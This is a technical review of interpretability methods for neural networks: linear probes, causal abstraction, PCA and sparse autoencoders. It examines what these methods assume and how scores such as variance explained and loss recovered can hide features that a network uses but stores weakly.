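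Later results support, with some qualifications, using the probe direction for classification and the mean difference for steering. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) tested truthfulness and sentiment in three language models. The best steering direction was never the best probe, and was always closer to the mean difference. For sentiment, a direction between the probe and the mean difference steered 27% to 56% more strongly than the mean difference, but this advantage shrank or disappeared with matched texts, possibly because the unmatched texts differed in more than sentiment, which would have contaminated the mean difference.

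### When any algorithm fits any network

To avoid missing structure that a narrow model class can't capture, an analyst could allow every possible function. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows what happens when an analyst does this in causal abstraction, a method for testing whether a network implements a given algorithm. The analyst chooses an alignment map, an invertible function that converts a layer's activations into a new set of variables, and assigns some of those variables to the algorithm's intermediate steps.

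To test the match, the analyst runs the network on two inputs, replaces one of these variables in the first run with its value from the second, converts the result back into an activation and runs the rest of the network. The analyst then makes the same swap in the algorithm. The score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. Most earlier work allowed only linear alignment maps.

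Sutter and colleagues prove that a perfect alignment map always exists under five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that they could be numbered one by one. All finite texts satisfy this.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to accommodate the algorithm's steps in order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
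- The network performs the task correctly.

The result covers swaps that use values produced by actual inputs. It holds because an activation that differs for every input identifies the input, so an unrestricted map can look up what the algorithm would have computed for it. After a swap, the map only has to convert the altered variables into an activation that leads to the output the algorithm requires, and the third condition guarantees that such an activation exists. The map then effectively contains the algorithm, so a perfect score is not evidence of how the network works, and two incompatible algorithms for the same task could both receive one.

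Maps learned from data can come close to this limit. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The algorithm they matched to the models checks whether the name before "gave" is the first or second one mentioned, and returns the other. Nonlinear maps matched this algorithm perfectly to models with random weights, which could not do the task at all. But in a separate task about whether pairs of vectors were equal, one algorithm's match stayed at about 50% with every type of map, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the limited capacity of their nonlinear maps.

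The non-linear representation dilemma is that a linear map may miss information the network stores in another form, but without the linear restriction there is no principled way to decide how complex a map may be. Hewitt and Liang encountered the same trade-off with probes, and interventions do not remove it.

A restriction on the map is a hypothesis about how the network stores information, and researchers can test it. Requiring each step of an algorithm to correspond to its own neurons expresses one such hypothesis, and allowing linear combinations of neurons expresses another. Sutter and colleagues describe both in these terms, and their experiments show how the tests might work. As the largest Pythia model they studied learned the task, the scores of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy. The most complex nonlinear maps scored almost perfectly throughout, even before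 training. Because the linear maps failed on the untrained model, their later success is better evidence about what the model had learned.

A map can also be tested on new data, because the theorem guarantees only that a perfect map exists, not that it will work on inputs outside the data used to find it. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, it scored low. The maps had done well on new sentences with familiar names, so the result depends on how different the new inputs are.

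These tests reduce the problem but do not remove it. Sutter and colleagues say their results incline them towards the linear hypothesis for this task, but that they cannot formally justify the preference. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that even they may have learned part of the task themselves.

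## What do principal components and sparse dictionaries assume?

An analyst who fits a boolean rule or a probe has to name the concepts first. Principal component analysis (PCA) and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) instead search the activations for recurring directions. Without named concepts, they need another criterion for choosing among directions, and that criterion determines what ends up in the residual.

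### What PCA keeps

PCA subtracts the average activation, so that each neuron has a mean of zero, and then finds the direction along which the activations vary most. For a direction u of length 1, the variance is uᵀCu, where C is the covariance matrix, a table of how each pair of neurons varies together. The direction of greatest variance is an eigenvector of C, meaning that Cu = λu, and its eigenvalue λ equals the variance along it. The eigenvectors are at right angles to one another. PCA ranks them from largest eigenvalue to smallest, and the analyst keeps the first k.

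The fitted model replaces each activation with its projection onto those k directions. The residual is perpendicular to the projection, so by Pythagoras' theorem their squared lengths add up to the squared length of the activation. Keeping the k directions with the most variance therefore makes the squared residual as small as any k directions can. The FVU is the sum of the discarded eigenvalues divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues.

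This calculation doesn't use the network's output. Suppose a layer stores two independent features of a sentence in perpendicular directions. The language feature is +10 for French and −10 for English. The negation feature is +1 for sentences with a negation and −1 for those without. If all four combinations are equally common, the variances are 100 and 1. The first principal component is the language direction, and it explains 100/101 of the variance, or about 99%. If an analyst keeps only this component, the FVU is about 1% and the residual is exactly the negation feature.

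Now suppose a later unit detects whether the sentence contains a negation. Its output is always correct with the original activations. With the PCA reconstruction, its negation input is 0 for every sentence, so its output is no better than chance. The original network can use the negation feature despite its small size, because a later layer can give negation a weight ten times as large as the weight on language, so that both have equal influence. PCA doesn't account for this because it uses only the activations, not the weights later applied to them.

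The result also depends on units. Analysts commonly divide each neuron's activation by its standard deviation before fitting. If each of the two features lies along a single neuron, this gives both a variance of 1, so PCA no longer ranks one above the other.

### Where to draw the line

The analyst must also choose k. *PCA meets RG* (Bradde and Bialek, 2016) describes a favourable case, in which a few eigenvalues stand well above the rest and account for most of the variance. The system is then low-dimensional and PCA works. More commonly, the eigenvalues decline smoothly, so any division between important and unimportant components is arbitrary.

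For example, suppose a layer has 1,000 components and the variance of each is inversely proportional to its rank (1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on). An analyst has to keep about 220 components to explain 80% of the variance, about 470 to explain 90%, and about 690 to explain 95%. The variances give no reason to prefer one of these targets, but the choice determines whether hundreds of components count as signal or noise.

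Bradde and Bialek found a spectrum of this kind in recordings of 160 neurons in a vertebrate retina. They combined eight successive time steps, which gave 1,280 variables, and the eigenvalues were essentially continuous. Equally large samples of uncorrelated variables would not have produced such a spectrum. They removed more and more of the smallest components, rather than choosing one cutoff, and tracked the distribution of what was left. This procedure came from the renormalization group in physics. They measured the distribution's normalized fourth moment, which is 3 for a Gaussian. In the retina it levelled off well above 3, even though averaging over many small components might have brought it close to that value.

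Bradde and Bialek's analysis of share prices shows that a cutoff can sometimes have a sound basis. They used random matrix theory to predict the eigenvalues that purely random data would give for 2,048 assets and 2,356 trading days. This let them separate components dominated by sampling noise from a smaller but still large number with a non-Gaussian distribution. Noise here means the error from estimating correlations with too few days of data. With a neural network, an analyst can usually reduce this error by running more inputs, so it doesn't explain variance that persists in the small components.

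### Features that a network uses but stores weakly

The language and negation example is invented, but trained networks can be almost as lopsided. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to give two separate answers about a string of 32 bits. The easy answer was the value of one bit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other bits was odd. The remaining bits were irrelevant. The networks learned to give both answers perfectly, even on new inputs. Once computed, each feature had the same role, which was to determine one output.

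*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) measures how strongly networks represent each feature by fitting a regression that predicts the last hidden layer's activations from the feature's value, then recording the share of variance explained. In one network, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard feature only about 5%.

Part of the gap comes from the order of learning. The networks learned the easy feature almost at once, and its share of the variance kept growing while they learned the hard one. Training the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. Another cause is that a network can compute a complicated feature in several ways. For instance, it could compute "exactly one of two bits is 1" as "at least one, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first", which involve different intermediate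 quantities. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard feature first and counted the variance explained by any pattern of its four input bits, the gap vanished. So some of the variance that a regression on the finished feature leaves unexplained may come from the steps the network uses to compute it.

PCA inherits the imbalance between easy and hard features. When the researchers kept only the first two principal components of one network's activations, the network still gave every easy answer correctly but did no better than chance on the hard ones. Its hard answers improved only when they kept at least four components. Training networks on more easy features pushed the hard feature into even later components. Yet the hard feature's direction had a causal effect on the network's answers. Adding or subtracting it reversed the hard answers without changing the easy ones, and this took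 a smaller change than reversing the easy answers did.

An analyst who regresses activations on task variables runs the same risk. They could dismiss the hard feature because it explains 5% of the activity, even though one of the network's two outputs depends on it. Representational similarity analysis can mislead in another way. It measures the distance between each pair of inputs in one system's activations, does the same for a second system, and correlates the two sets of distances. Features with more variance contribute more to the distances, so two networks that both computed hard features looked less similar to each other than either did to a network that computed only easy ones.

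Neuroscientists often measure how well one person's brain activity predicts another's and treat the result as a "noise ceiling", the best score a model could be expected to reach. Lampinen and colleagues (2025) warn that the activity that one brain fails to predict in another may include features that both brains compute but represent in incompatible ways. A model could then reach the ceiling and still miss important parts of the computation.

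The imbalance doesn't always favour easy features. In one set of experiments on images, colour, the easiest feature to learn, explained more variance in ordinary convolutional networks, while shape, the hardest, explained more in ResNets. Some small networks trained with dropout and Adam slightly favoured hard features by the end of training. Features present in 10% of the training data also explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%. An analyst therefore can't correct for the imbalance by assuming it always has the same cause or direction.

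Ignoring variance would not help either. Lampinen and colleagues point out that in their two-output network, all but two dimensions of the last hidden layer must be irrelevant to behaviour, so most of the small components are noise in that sense. They also argue that the easy features found by variance-based methods are real and that the network uses them, so the results are incomplete rather than inaccurate. Interventions only partly solve this problem, because researchers usually use PCA, regression or clustering to choose what to intervene on.

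### The objective of a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder can have far more directions than the layer has neurons, so it avoids PCA's limit on their number. Its encoder converts an activation x into a list of strengths, z = g(Wᵀx + b), in which the function g sets most entries to zero. Each entry of z is called a latent. The decoder rebuilds the activation as x̂ = Dz + c, where the columns of D are the dictionary's directions and c is a constant offset. Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary to minimise

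‖x − x̂‖² + λR(z),

summed over all the activations in the training set. The first term is the squared length of the SAE error. The second is a penalty that grows with the number or total strength of the active latents, and λ sets how much sparsity counts relative to accuracy.

In the original design, g is the ReLU function and R(z) is the sum of the strengths. Suppose an activation contains a single feature of strength v, and the dictionary has a direction of length 1 for it. The loss is (v − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = v − λ/2, or at z = 0 if v is less than λ/2. With λ = 2, a feature of strength 10 is reconstructed with strength 9, and a feature of strength 1 or less goes entirely into the residual. Two later designs avoid this shrinkage. JumpReLU SAEs have a penalty that counts the active latents, so including the feature lowers the loss only if v² exceeds λ. TopK SAEs have no penalty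 but keep only the k largest latents for each activation.

All three designs use squared error, so reconstructing strong features reduces the loss more than reconstructing weak ones. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that SAEs may therefore, like PCA, be biased against low-variance features that matter to the network.

*Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager et al., 2026) interprets the objective in Bayesian terms. Minimising the loss is equivalent to finding the most probable strengths z given the activation, under two assumptions about how activations arise. The penalty corresponds to a prior, a statement of which strengths are likely before seeing any data. The squared error corresponds to the assumption that an activation equals a sum of dictionary directions plus Gaussian noise, equally large in every direction, so an SAE's objective already assumes that the residual is noise.

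The model behind the objective assumes that every concept in a network corresponds to a fixed direction and varies only in strength, and that only a few concepts are active at a time. Because the loss is a sum of separate terms, one for each activation, the model also treats the concepts in one word as independent of those in the next.

These assumptions are simplifications, but methods that make them have found many features that people can interpret. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025), a paper critical of SAEs, lists examples from earlier work: latents for the Golden Gate Bridge, sycophantic phrases and Hebrew script in language models; latents for barbers, dog shadows and faces in a crowd in vision models; and some latents that correlate with binding sites in protein models. Researchers did not have to specify these concepts in advance. Shi and colleagues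 add that features found by such methods have helped researchers detect concepts and change a model's behaviour in particular settings.

But the number of interpretable features is weaker evidence than it appears. Shi and colleagues also describe a 2026 experiment in which Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs whose directions could barely move from their random starting values. These SAEs scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. A list of interpretable latents also doesn't show which concepts it leaves out.

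### Which concepts each design can find

Hindupur and colleagues worked out which concepts different SAE designs can isolate. In their analysis, a latent can represent a single concept only if the region of activation space where it is active contains that concept's activations and excludes those of other concepts.

In a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE, a latent is active wherever a weighted sum of the neurons exceeds a threshold. The boundary is flat, so the latent can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from everything else. If the activations of three concepts lie on one line, near 1, 2 and 3, a single threshold can isolate the concept at 1 or the one at 3, but not the one at 2, because any side of a threshold that contains 2 also contains 1 or 3.

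A TopK latent activates only when its pre-activation is among the k largest, so the region where it activates is more flexible in shape. It can separate concepts that differ in angle. But the SAE activates the same number of latents for every input, which suits concepts that all have the same number of dimensions.

To test the effect of flat boundaries, Hindupur and colleagues trained SAEs on clusters of points in a plane, with each cluster standing for a concept. They scored latents by F1, which is 1 if a latent is active for every example of a concept and for nothing else. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs scored 1 on a cluster that a straight line could separate from the rest, but at most 0.5 on a cluster that no straight line could separate.

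A second experiment used five clusters in a 128-dimensional space. They had similar total variance but spanned 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. A TopK SAE explained at least 80% of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded the cluster's number of dimensions. With k = 8, for example, it left more than 20% of the variance in the residual for every cluster except the 6-dimensional one. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs adapted better because they can activate more latents for some concepts than for others.

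| SAE design | Concepts without a flat boundary | Concepts with different numbers of dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Misses them | Adapts |
| JumpReLU | Misses them | Adapts |
| TopK | Partly handles them, if they differ in angle | Adapts poorly |

Experiments on trained networks gave similar but less clear-cut results. In a small transformer trained on sentences from an artificial grammar, TopK SAEs needed different values of k to reconstruct different parts of speech. In the vision model DINOv2, ReLU and JumpReLU latents isolated some image classes better than others. SpaDE, which Hindupur and colleagues designed to handle both difficulties, isolated concepts better in all of these tests, but it makes its own assumption that concepts are separated by distance.

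Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments were limited to mutually exclusive concepts, so each point belonged to one cluster. SAEs are meant for activations that combine several concepts, and the researchers expect latents to occur together differently there. The results show that designs with similar overall scores can leave different concepts in the residual, but not how often this happens in a large language model.

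### Days of the week

A concept can also have a shape that a list of directions doesn't record. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear (2024)* reports that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in a circle, and the months of the year in another. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B used such circles to do arithmetic with days and months, for example to work out which day comes two days after Monday.

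Suppose the days of the week lie in order around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at angle zero and each later day a seventh of a turn further on. Moving forward two days is then a rotation by two sevenths of a turn, whatever the starting day. A sparse dictionary with seven directions, one for each day, can reconstruct every day exactly with a single latent of strength 1. A dictionary with three directions, spaced a third of a turn apart starting at Monday, can also reconstruct every day exactly, but Tuesday then needs two latents, with strengths of about 1.1 and 0.9. This makes the sparsity penalty for Tuesday nearly twice as large, so training favours seven separate directions if the dictionary has enough latents.

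Both dictionaries leave a residual of zero, so looking for structure there would reveal nothing. An analyst who read the latents one at a time would find seven unrelated day detectors and no sign of the rotation. The order of the days appears only in the angles between the dictionary's directions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds? (2026)* describes more generally how an SAE can capture a curved concept with a group of directions whose combinations include the whole curve, even though no single direction represents the concept.

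This example also counts partly in favour of SAEs, because *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* used them to find the circles. The dictionaries had retained the information, and researchers recovered it by looking for features with more than one dimension.

The circle is also a model that researchers chose to fit. *Spokes, not a Ring (2026)* examines Llama-3.1-8B on sentences that are uncertain between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." The main set has 6,720 prompts and covers all 21 pairs of days at five levels of relative confidence. These prompts can distinguish between shapes that place the seven individual days at the same points. If Llama could only represent points on the circle, an even mixture of Monday and Thursday would have to lie on it, perhaps between Tuesday and Wednesday, where it would look like uncertainty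 between those two days. If Llama instead averaged the two days' vectors, the result would lie well inside the circle, at 0.22 of its radius. For neighbouring days, the average would lie at 0.90 of the radius, which is much harder to distinguish from the circle. If each day is a spoke with its own variable strength, a dictionary with one direction per day would describe the representation better than the circle suggests.

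### Words that depend on earlier words

Language models process text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and compute an activation for each. The assumption that successive activations are independent is the easiest of the three to check, because text obviously has structure over time. A story about a shop will probably still be about the shop in the next sentence. Lubana and colleagues measured how much of this structure appears in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B.

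The number of dimensions needed to describe the activations grew steadily with a token's position in the text. An SAE's objective has the same penalty at every position, so it assumes that the typical number of active concepts is constant. The correlations between neighbouring activations also changed with position, and combinations of the activations from the preceding 500 tokens explained up to 80% of the variance of the current one. The independence assumption is therefore wrong for these models, although that alone doesn't prove SAEs miss anything important.

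Lubana and colleagues built an alternative, the Temporal SAE, which divides each activation into two parts. An attention layer, which can draw on all the earlier tokens, estimates the part that is predictable from context. An ordinary sparse encoder then describes the rest, which they treat as new information and call the novel part. They assume independence from token to token only for the novel part.

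On activations from Gemma-2-2B, the Temporal SAE fitted about as well as the best standard design. It explained 73% of the variance on simple stories, 79% on web text and 75% on code, compared with 72%, 79% and 75% for a variant of the TopK design. However, the two models' latents captured different things. The researchers split the sequence of activations into slowly and quickly changing parts and measured how closely the similarities between tokens in each part matched the similarities in each set of latents, with a score of 1 meaning a perfect match.

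| Latents | Match with slow part | Match with fast part |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU SAE | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| TopK SAE | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| Temporal SAE, predictable part | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| Temporal SAE, novel part | 0.19 | 0.75 |

In stories, the predictable latents grouped tokens by event, such as a visit to a shop, while standard SAE latents mostly grouped repetitions of the same word. A second test used sentences that invite a wrong reading, such as "The old man the boat", in which "man" is a verb. Grouping tokens by standard SAE latents suggested the wrong reading, while the predictable latents linked the words according to the correct reading. Earlier work had shown that language models can find the correct reading. Across 50 such sentences and 50 unambiguous versions ("The sailors man the boat"), only the predictable latents gave consistent similarities between the parts of the sentence.

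Some of this advantage follows from the design. Unlike a standard SAE, the predictable part has access to earlier tokens, so one would expect it to change more slowly and reflect context better. The sentence tests are also small, and GPT-5 wrote the examples. The comparison still shows that a standard SAE can explain three quarters of the variance while its latents reflect little of the structure that extends across a sentence or a story.

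The Temporal SAE also keeps a weaker form of the assumption it was meant to correct. Surprising words may well come in clusters, for example when a text changes subject, but its prior doesn't account for this.

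## What do scores such as variance explained and loss recovered hide?

Researchers calculate variance explained in at least three ways, and the same fit can get very different scores. The usual version, 1 minus the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), pools the squared residuals from all inputs and neurons. A second version averages the unexplained shares of the individual inputs. Suppose one activation has a squared distance of 100 from the mean and a squared residual of 10, and another has a squared distance of 1 and a squared residual of 0.9. Pooling leaves 10.9 out of 101 unexplained, so the fit explains 89% of the variance. Averaging the two unexplained shares, 10% and 90%, gives only 50% explained.

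The third version computes the fraction of variance explained for each neuron, then averages over neurons. In the previous section's example of a language feature and a much weaker negation feature, the first principal component explained 99% of the variance. If each feature has its own neuron, that component explains all of the language neuron's variance and none of the negation neuron's, so the average is 50%.

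Even under a single definition of the score, very different descriptions of activations can score similarly. *StefanHex's Shortform*, a series of short online posts, compared SAEs with plain clustering, which sorts activations into groups of similar ones. Clustering explained roughly as much variance as standard SAEs. An SAE treats each activation as a sum of features, while clustering treats it as a member of a group. The score gives little reason to prefer either view.

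A perfect score can also be uninformative. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, point out that an infinitely large dictionary could have a direction for every possible activation, and so reconstruct each one perfectly with a single latent. It would reveal no structure. They also found that TopK SAEs in GPT-2 small damaged the network's predictions less than other designs with the same squared error, so squared error doesn't fully determine the effect on predictions. For this reason, researchers often report a second score that measures the damage directly.

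### Loss recovered

A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next. Its cross-entropy loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14%, and a loss of 3 to about 5%.

To calculate loss recovered, as *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) sets out, a researcher runs the model three times on the same text. The first run is normal, the second replaces one layer's activations with the SAE's reconstructions, and the third replaces them with zeros. The score is

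loss recovered = (L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_original).

Loss recovered is 1 if replacing the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction doesn't increase the loss, and 0 if it increases the loss as much as replacing them with zeros does. For example, if the loss is 2 originally, 3 with the SAE and 13 with zeros, the score is (13 − 3)/(13 − 2) = 10/11, or about 91%.

The score looks high because the baseline is so poor. A model that gave equal probability to each of 50,000 tokens would have a loss of 10.8, so the baseline's loss of 13 is worse than blind guessing. Zeroing the residual stream, the running sum of layer outputs, removes everything the earlier layers computed and gives the later layers an input unlike any in training, so almost any reconstruction does better. With a less extreme baseline, such as a simple model with a loss of 5, the same SAE would score (5 − 3)/(5 −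 2), or 67%.

The baseline can also make a good reconstruction look bad. If an SAE replaces the output of a single component, the residual stream still carries everything else, so zeroing that component might raise the loss only from 2 to 2.5. An SAE that raised it to 2.1 would then score 80%, less than the SAE in the first example, even though it raised the loss by only a tenth as much. Scores from different parts of a network are therefore not comparable unless researchers also report the losses. Researchers still zero the residual stream as a baseline, and *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does so in its main test of whether reconstructions preserve a model's predictions.

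### Measuring the damage in training compute

Gao and colleagues instead propose measuring the compute needed to train a language model from scratch to the same loss as the model with the SAE inserted, as a share of the original model's training compute.

The conversion needs a scaling curve, which relates loss to training compute for a family of models. Suppose loss is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is the compute, so that ten times as much compute lowers the loss by about 11%. Training a model to a loss of L_SAE would then take (L_original/L_SAE)²⁰ of the original compute. With an original loss of 2 and a baseline loss of 13, the two measures compare as follows.

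| Loss with SAE | Loss recovered | Equivalent share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 100% | 100% |
| 2.1 | 99.1% | 38% |
| 2.2 | 98.2% | 15% |
| 2.5 | 95.5% | 1.2% |
| 3.0 | 90.9% | 0.03% |

These figures come from an invented curve, and real curves flatten as loss approaches the minimum set by the unpredictability of text. But a real case looks similar. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4, and it recovered 98.2% of the loss relative to zeroing the activations. With the SAE inserted, GPT-4's loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

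That result is for one SAE at one layer. To trace how the features in one layer produce those in the next, an analyst has to insert SAEs at several layers, and their errors may add up.

The compute measure requires a reliable scaling curve, which few people outside the company that trained the model have. It also doesn't capture differences in ability between models with the same loss. For example, GPT-4 with an SAE inserted might keep most of its factual knowledge but lose much of its skill at long calculations, while a smaller model with the same loss might be weaker at both.

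Neither measure shows that the dictionary found the features the network uses. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs like those in the previous section, whose directions could barely move from their random starting values, also closely matched fully trained ReLU SAEs on cross-entropy loss and sometimes beat them. Even versions with the encoder or the dictionary completely frozen did only modestly worse. An SAE can therefore preserve predictions well when training has barely adjusted its directions. *Beyond Redundancy* treats a high loss recovered as a sign that an SAE has captured the features most important to the model's predictions, and these results give reason to doubt that interpretation.

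The same comparison found similar results with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the modified model's probabilities for all possible next tokens differ from the original's. Loss uses only the probability of the token that actually came next, so an increase on one token can cancel a decrease on another in the average. Suppose the original model has losses of 1 and 3 on two tokens, and the modified model has losses of 3 and 1. The average is 2 in both cases and loss recovered is 100%, although the predictions have changed considerably on both tokens. KL divergence would detect the change, which makes it a better measure of faithfulness, but it is usually averaged over tokens too.

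### How much does an explanation have to recover?

In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, an online dialogue between researchers, one participant argues that explanations of large models need to recover about 99% of performance. GPT-2 small, a much older and weaker model, already covers most of the distance from a damaged model to GPT-4, so an explanation could score well while describing only abilities that GPT-2 small shares. By the participant's rough calculation, recovering less than 98% would reduce GPT-4 to the level of GPT-3.5, even with a stricter baseline than zeroing, such as a model that predicts tokens only from their overall frequency or from the previous token. Such an explanation might entirely miss a danger that arises only from abilities GPT-4 has and GPT-3.5 lacks.

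Another suggestion in the dialogue is to measure how much of the difference between GPT-2 and GPT-4 an explanation covers. The reply is that this only rescales the score. Researchers would still have to decide how high it needs to be.

Even an explanation of a single component can fall far short of 99%. In GPT-2 small, researchers studied an attention head, a component that moves information between tokens. They found that it mainly does "copy suppression", which means lowering the probability of repeating words from earlier in the text. When they restricted the head to this behaviour, it kept 77% of its effect on the loss. With a more specific account of how the head does this, the figure fell to between 30% and 40%.

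Part of a shortfall in loss recovered may come from the replacement procedure rather than from an error in the explanation. Replacing part of a network can push the rest into an unfamiliar state, for example when one attention head normally cancels part of another's output. The more sceptical participant sees no reason to assume that the procedure, rather than a serious error in the explanation, caused the shortfall. Retraining the rest of the network around the replacement could help separate the two causes, but the retrained parts might also learn to do whatever the explanation left out.

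The strongest objection to the 99% target is that GPT-4 may differ from GPT-3.5 mainly in a few crucial places, where one is right and the other wrong, rather than by being slightly better everywhere. An explanation of those places could be valuable even if its overall score is low. But an explanation could also recover 99% of the loss and still miss them, which weakens the case for relying on the overall score.

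### Stating the precision of an interpretation

Vaintrob argues in *Dmitry's Koan* that an interpretation holds only at some level of precision, so researchers should say which level they mean. His table of short word sequences, described in the first section, scores high but is too coarse to match GPT-1, or even a much smaller transformer, as a language model. He suggests that something like a logarithmic scale would better reflect this difference in quality, because the last small reductions in loss account for most of what makes a large model useful.

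Every trained network contains some error that no one needs to interpret, so exact precision is also the wrong target. Vaintrob thinks researchers overlook one of the sources of error listed in the first section especially often, the approximation of one function by another. A network built from ReLUs computes a function made of flat pieces, so it can only approximate a smooth curve, however much data it has. He also criticises theorists who carefully estimate the error from one source, such as the finite sample, and forget that the error from another may be larger.

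Vaintrob argues that an analyst who tries to separate error from substance by explaining everything that lowers the loss would have to explain every memorised training example. Networks often seem to use only a fraction of their parameters for general rules, and there is theoretical and experimental evidence that each spare direction in the weights can store about one example. If a network that recognises handwritten digits needed 10% of its parameters for general rules, it could use the other 90% to memorise confusing images, each of which would lower the training loss slightly.

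Measuring loss on new data removes most of the effect of these memories, since a memorised image rarely appears again. But memorising and generalising are not always distinct. A quotation from an obscure novel might appear a few dozen times on the internet, in both the training and test data. A mechanism that stores it helps on new text, but few people would think it as important to explain as the model's knowledge of Paris. Vaintrob therefore treats loss on test data as a practical but imperfect way to set the precision. Researchers would state a level of loss and compare only interpretations at that level.

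### Weakening a model to a chosen loss

Much interpretability work studies a single mechanism and doesn't try to reproduce the model's overall loss. To set the precision in such cases, Vaintrob proposes studying weakened versions of the model. The analyst starts with a series of models that runs from a random network to the trained one, in which neighbouring models have similar weights and mechanisms. The procedure then has three steps:

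1. Measure the loss of each model in the series.
2. Choose a level of loss, and find the model that has it.
3. Repeat the interpretability experiment on that model.

The simplest series consists of copies saved during training. Vaintrob doubts that it is the best choice, because networks often learn special cases before general rules, so an early copy might lack the mechanisms of interest. His alternative, "natural degradation", starts from the finished network and searches for nearby weights with the chosen, higher loss. The search uses Langevin sampling, which combines the usual training steps with random changes to the weights. It takes an amount of compute between that of fine-tuning the model and that of retraining it.

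Random changes to a network's weights should first destroy mechanisms that need precise weights but do little to reduce the loss, such as those that store memorised quotations. General mechanisms should last longer, so if a claimed mechanism still works in the weakened model, that would be evidence that it is general.

Vaintrob describes how this could help test the claim that a transformer gathers all the information about context in its early layers and only processes it further in the later ones. Researchers transplant late-layer activations from one text into another and check whether the model answers according to the first text, but the transplant itself also raises the loss, which makes the result harder to interpret. Vaintrob suggests comparing the loss after the transplant with the ordinary loss of the weakened models. If the two matched at some level of weakening, the claim would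 hold at that precision, though perhaps not at a finer one.

The analyst still has to choose the level. Vaintrob suggests using the difference in loss between the model under study and a much stronger one. If the model's predictions are that much worse than the best available, details that affect the loss by less than this difference are probably not worth explaining.

The essay reports no experiments that test these proposals. Vaintrob notes that fine-tuning changes a model's loss unpredictably, that some models can lower their loss merely by making their predictions more confident, and that loss may not be the best measure of precision. A commenter on the essay suggests that some mechanisms may appear only once a model reaches a certain size or quality. A weakened model might then lack such a mechanism, even if it was simple and important in the original.

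The procedure also removes details according to how much they contribute to the loss, which is a poor measure of how much they matter to people. A memorised quotation and a rare dangerous behaviour may contribute equally little, so someone looking for the behaviour could not safely use a precision chosen to exclude the quotation.

### Rare behaviour in an average

A rare behaviour has little effect on the usual scores. Suppose a behaviour affects one token in 10,000, and an SAE removes it completely, raising the loss on those tokens by 5. The average loss rises by 0.0005. With the earlier gap of 11 between the original model and the zero baseline, loss recovered falls by less than 0.005 percentage points. No one would notice this change, even if the behaviour was the reason for studying the model.

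High accuracy can also be misleading when most latents are inactive. EleutherAI researchers tried to replace a layer of a language model with predictions based on written descriptions of its SAE latents. The predictions correctly identified 90% of inactive latents, but if every latent were predicted this way, the model would need about 99.9% to produce coherent text. In a dictionary of 100,000 latents with 100 active at a time, 90% accuracy on the inactive ones would wrongly activate nearly 10,000. Accuracy of 99.9% would still wrongly activate about 100, as many as should be active.

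The descriptions found fewer than half of the active latents but most of the strongly active ones, which could be enough for coherent text. So the lower score was sometimes good enough even though the higher one was not. EleutherAI concluded that it could not rewrite a whole layer in natural language without severely damaging the model's performance.

### Agreement on familiar data

An average also depends on which inputs it covers. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested whether simplified versions of a network that matched it on familiar data also matched it on new kinds of data.

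They first trained small transformers on strings of nested brackets, such as "([]{})", with 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. The task was to choose the right closing bracket when the matching opening bracket was at least ten positions back. One test set reused arrangements from training with different types of bracket. Others used new arrangements or deeper nesting. The original networks were perfect on the familiar arrangements, almost perfect on new ones and about 75% accurate on deeper nesting.

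The researchers then simplified the attention mechanism in the second layer. An attention head computes a vector called a query for the current token and a vector called a key for each token it can look back to, and it takes most of its information from the tokens whose keys best match the query. Friedman and colleagues tried three simplifications:

- Singular value decomposition (SVD), which resembles PCA but doesn't subtract the average, kept only a few dimensions of the queries and keys.
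- Clustering replaced each query and key with the centre of its nearest cluster.
- One-hot attention made the head take all its information from the single best match.

They fitted the first two to activations from 1,000 training sequences, while the third didn't depend on any data.

With only four dimensions, the SVD version matched the original's predictions on nearly 100% of familiar arrangements. On new arrangements it often disagreed, even though the original was still almost always right. The clustered version showed a similar gap. An analyst who studied either version would have underestimated how well the network generalised.

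The errors suggest what the simplifications removed. The network finds the right opening bracket by comparing levels of nesting. The strongest dimensions recorded coarse information, such as whether the level was odd or even, which was often enough on familiar strings. The network also used finer distinctions, which became important on harder strings. When simplified to eight dimensions, the network failed on some strings with 11 or 12 levels that the original handled correctly.

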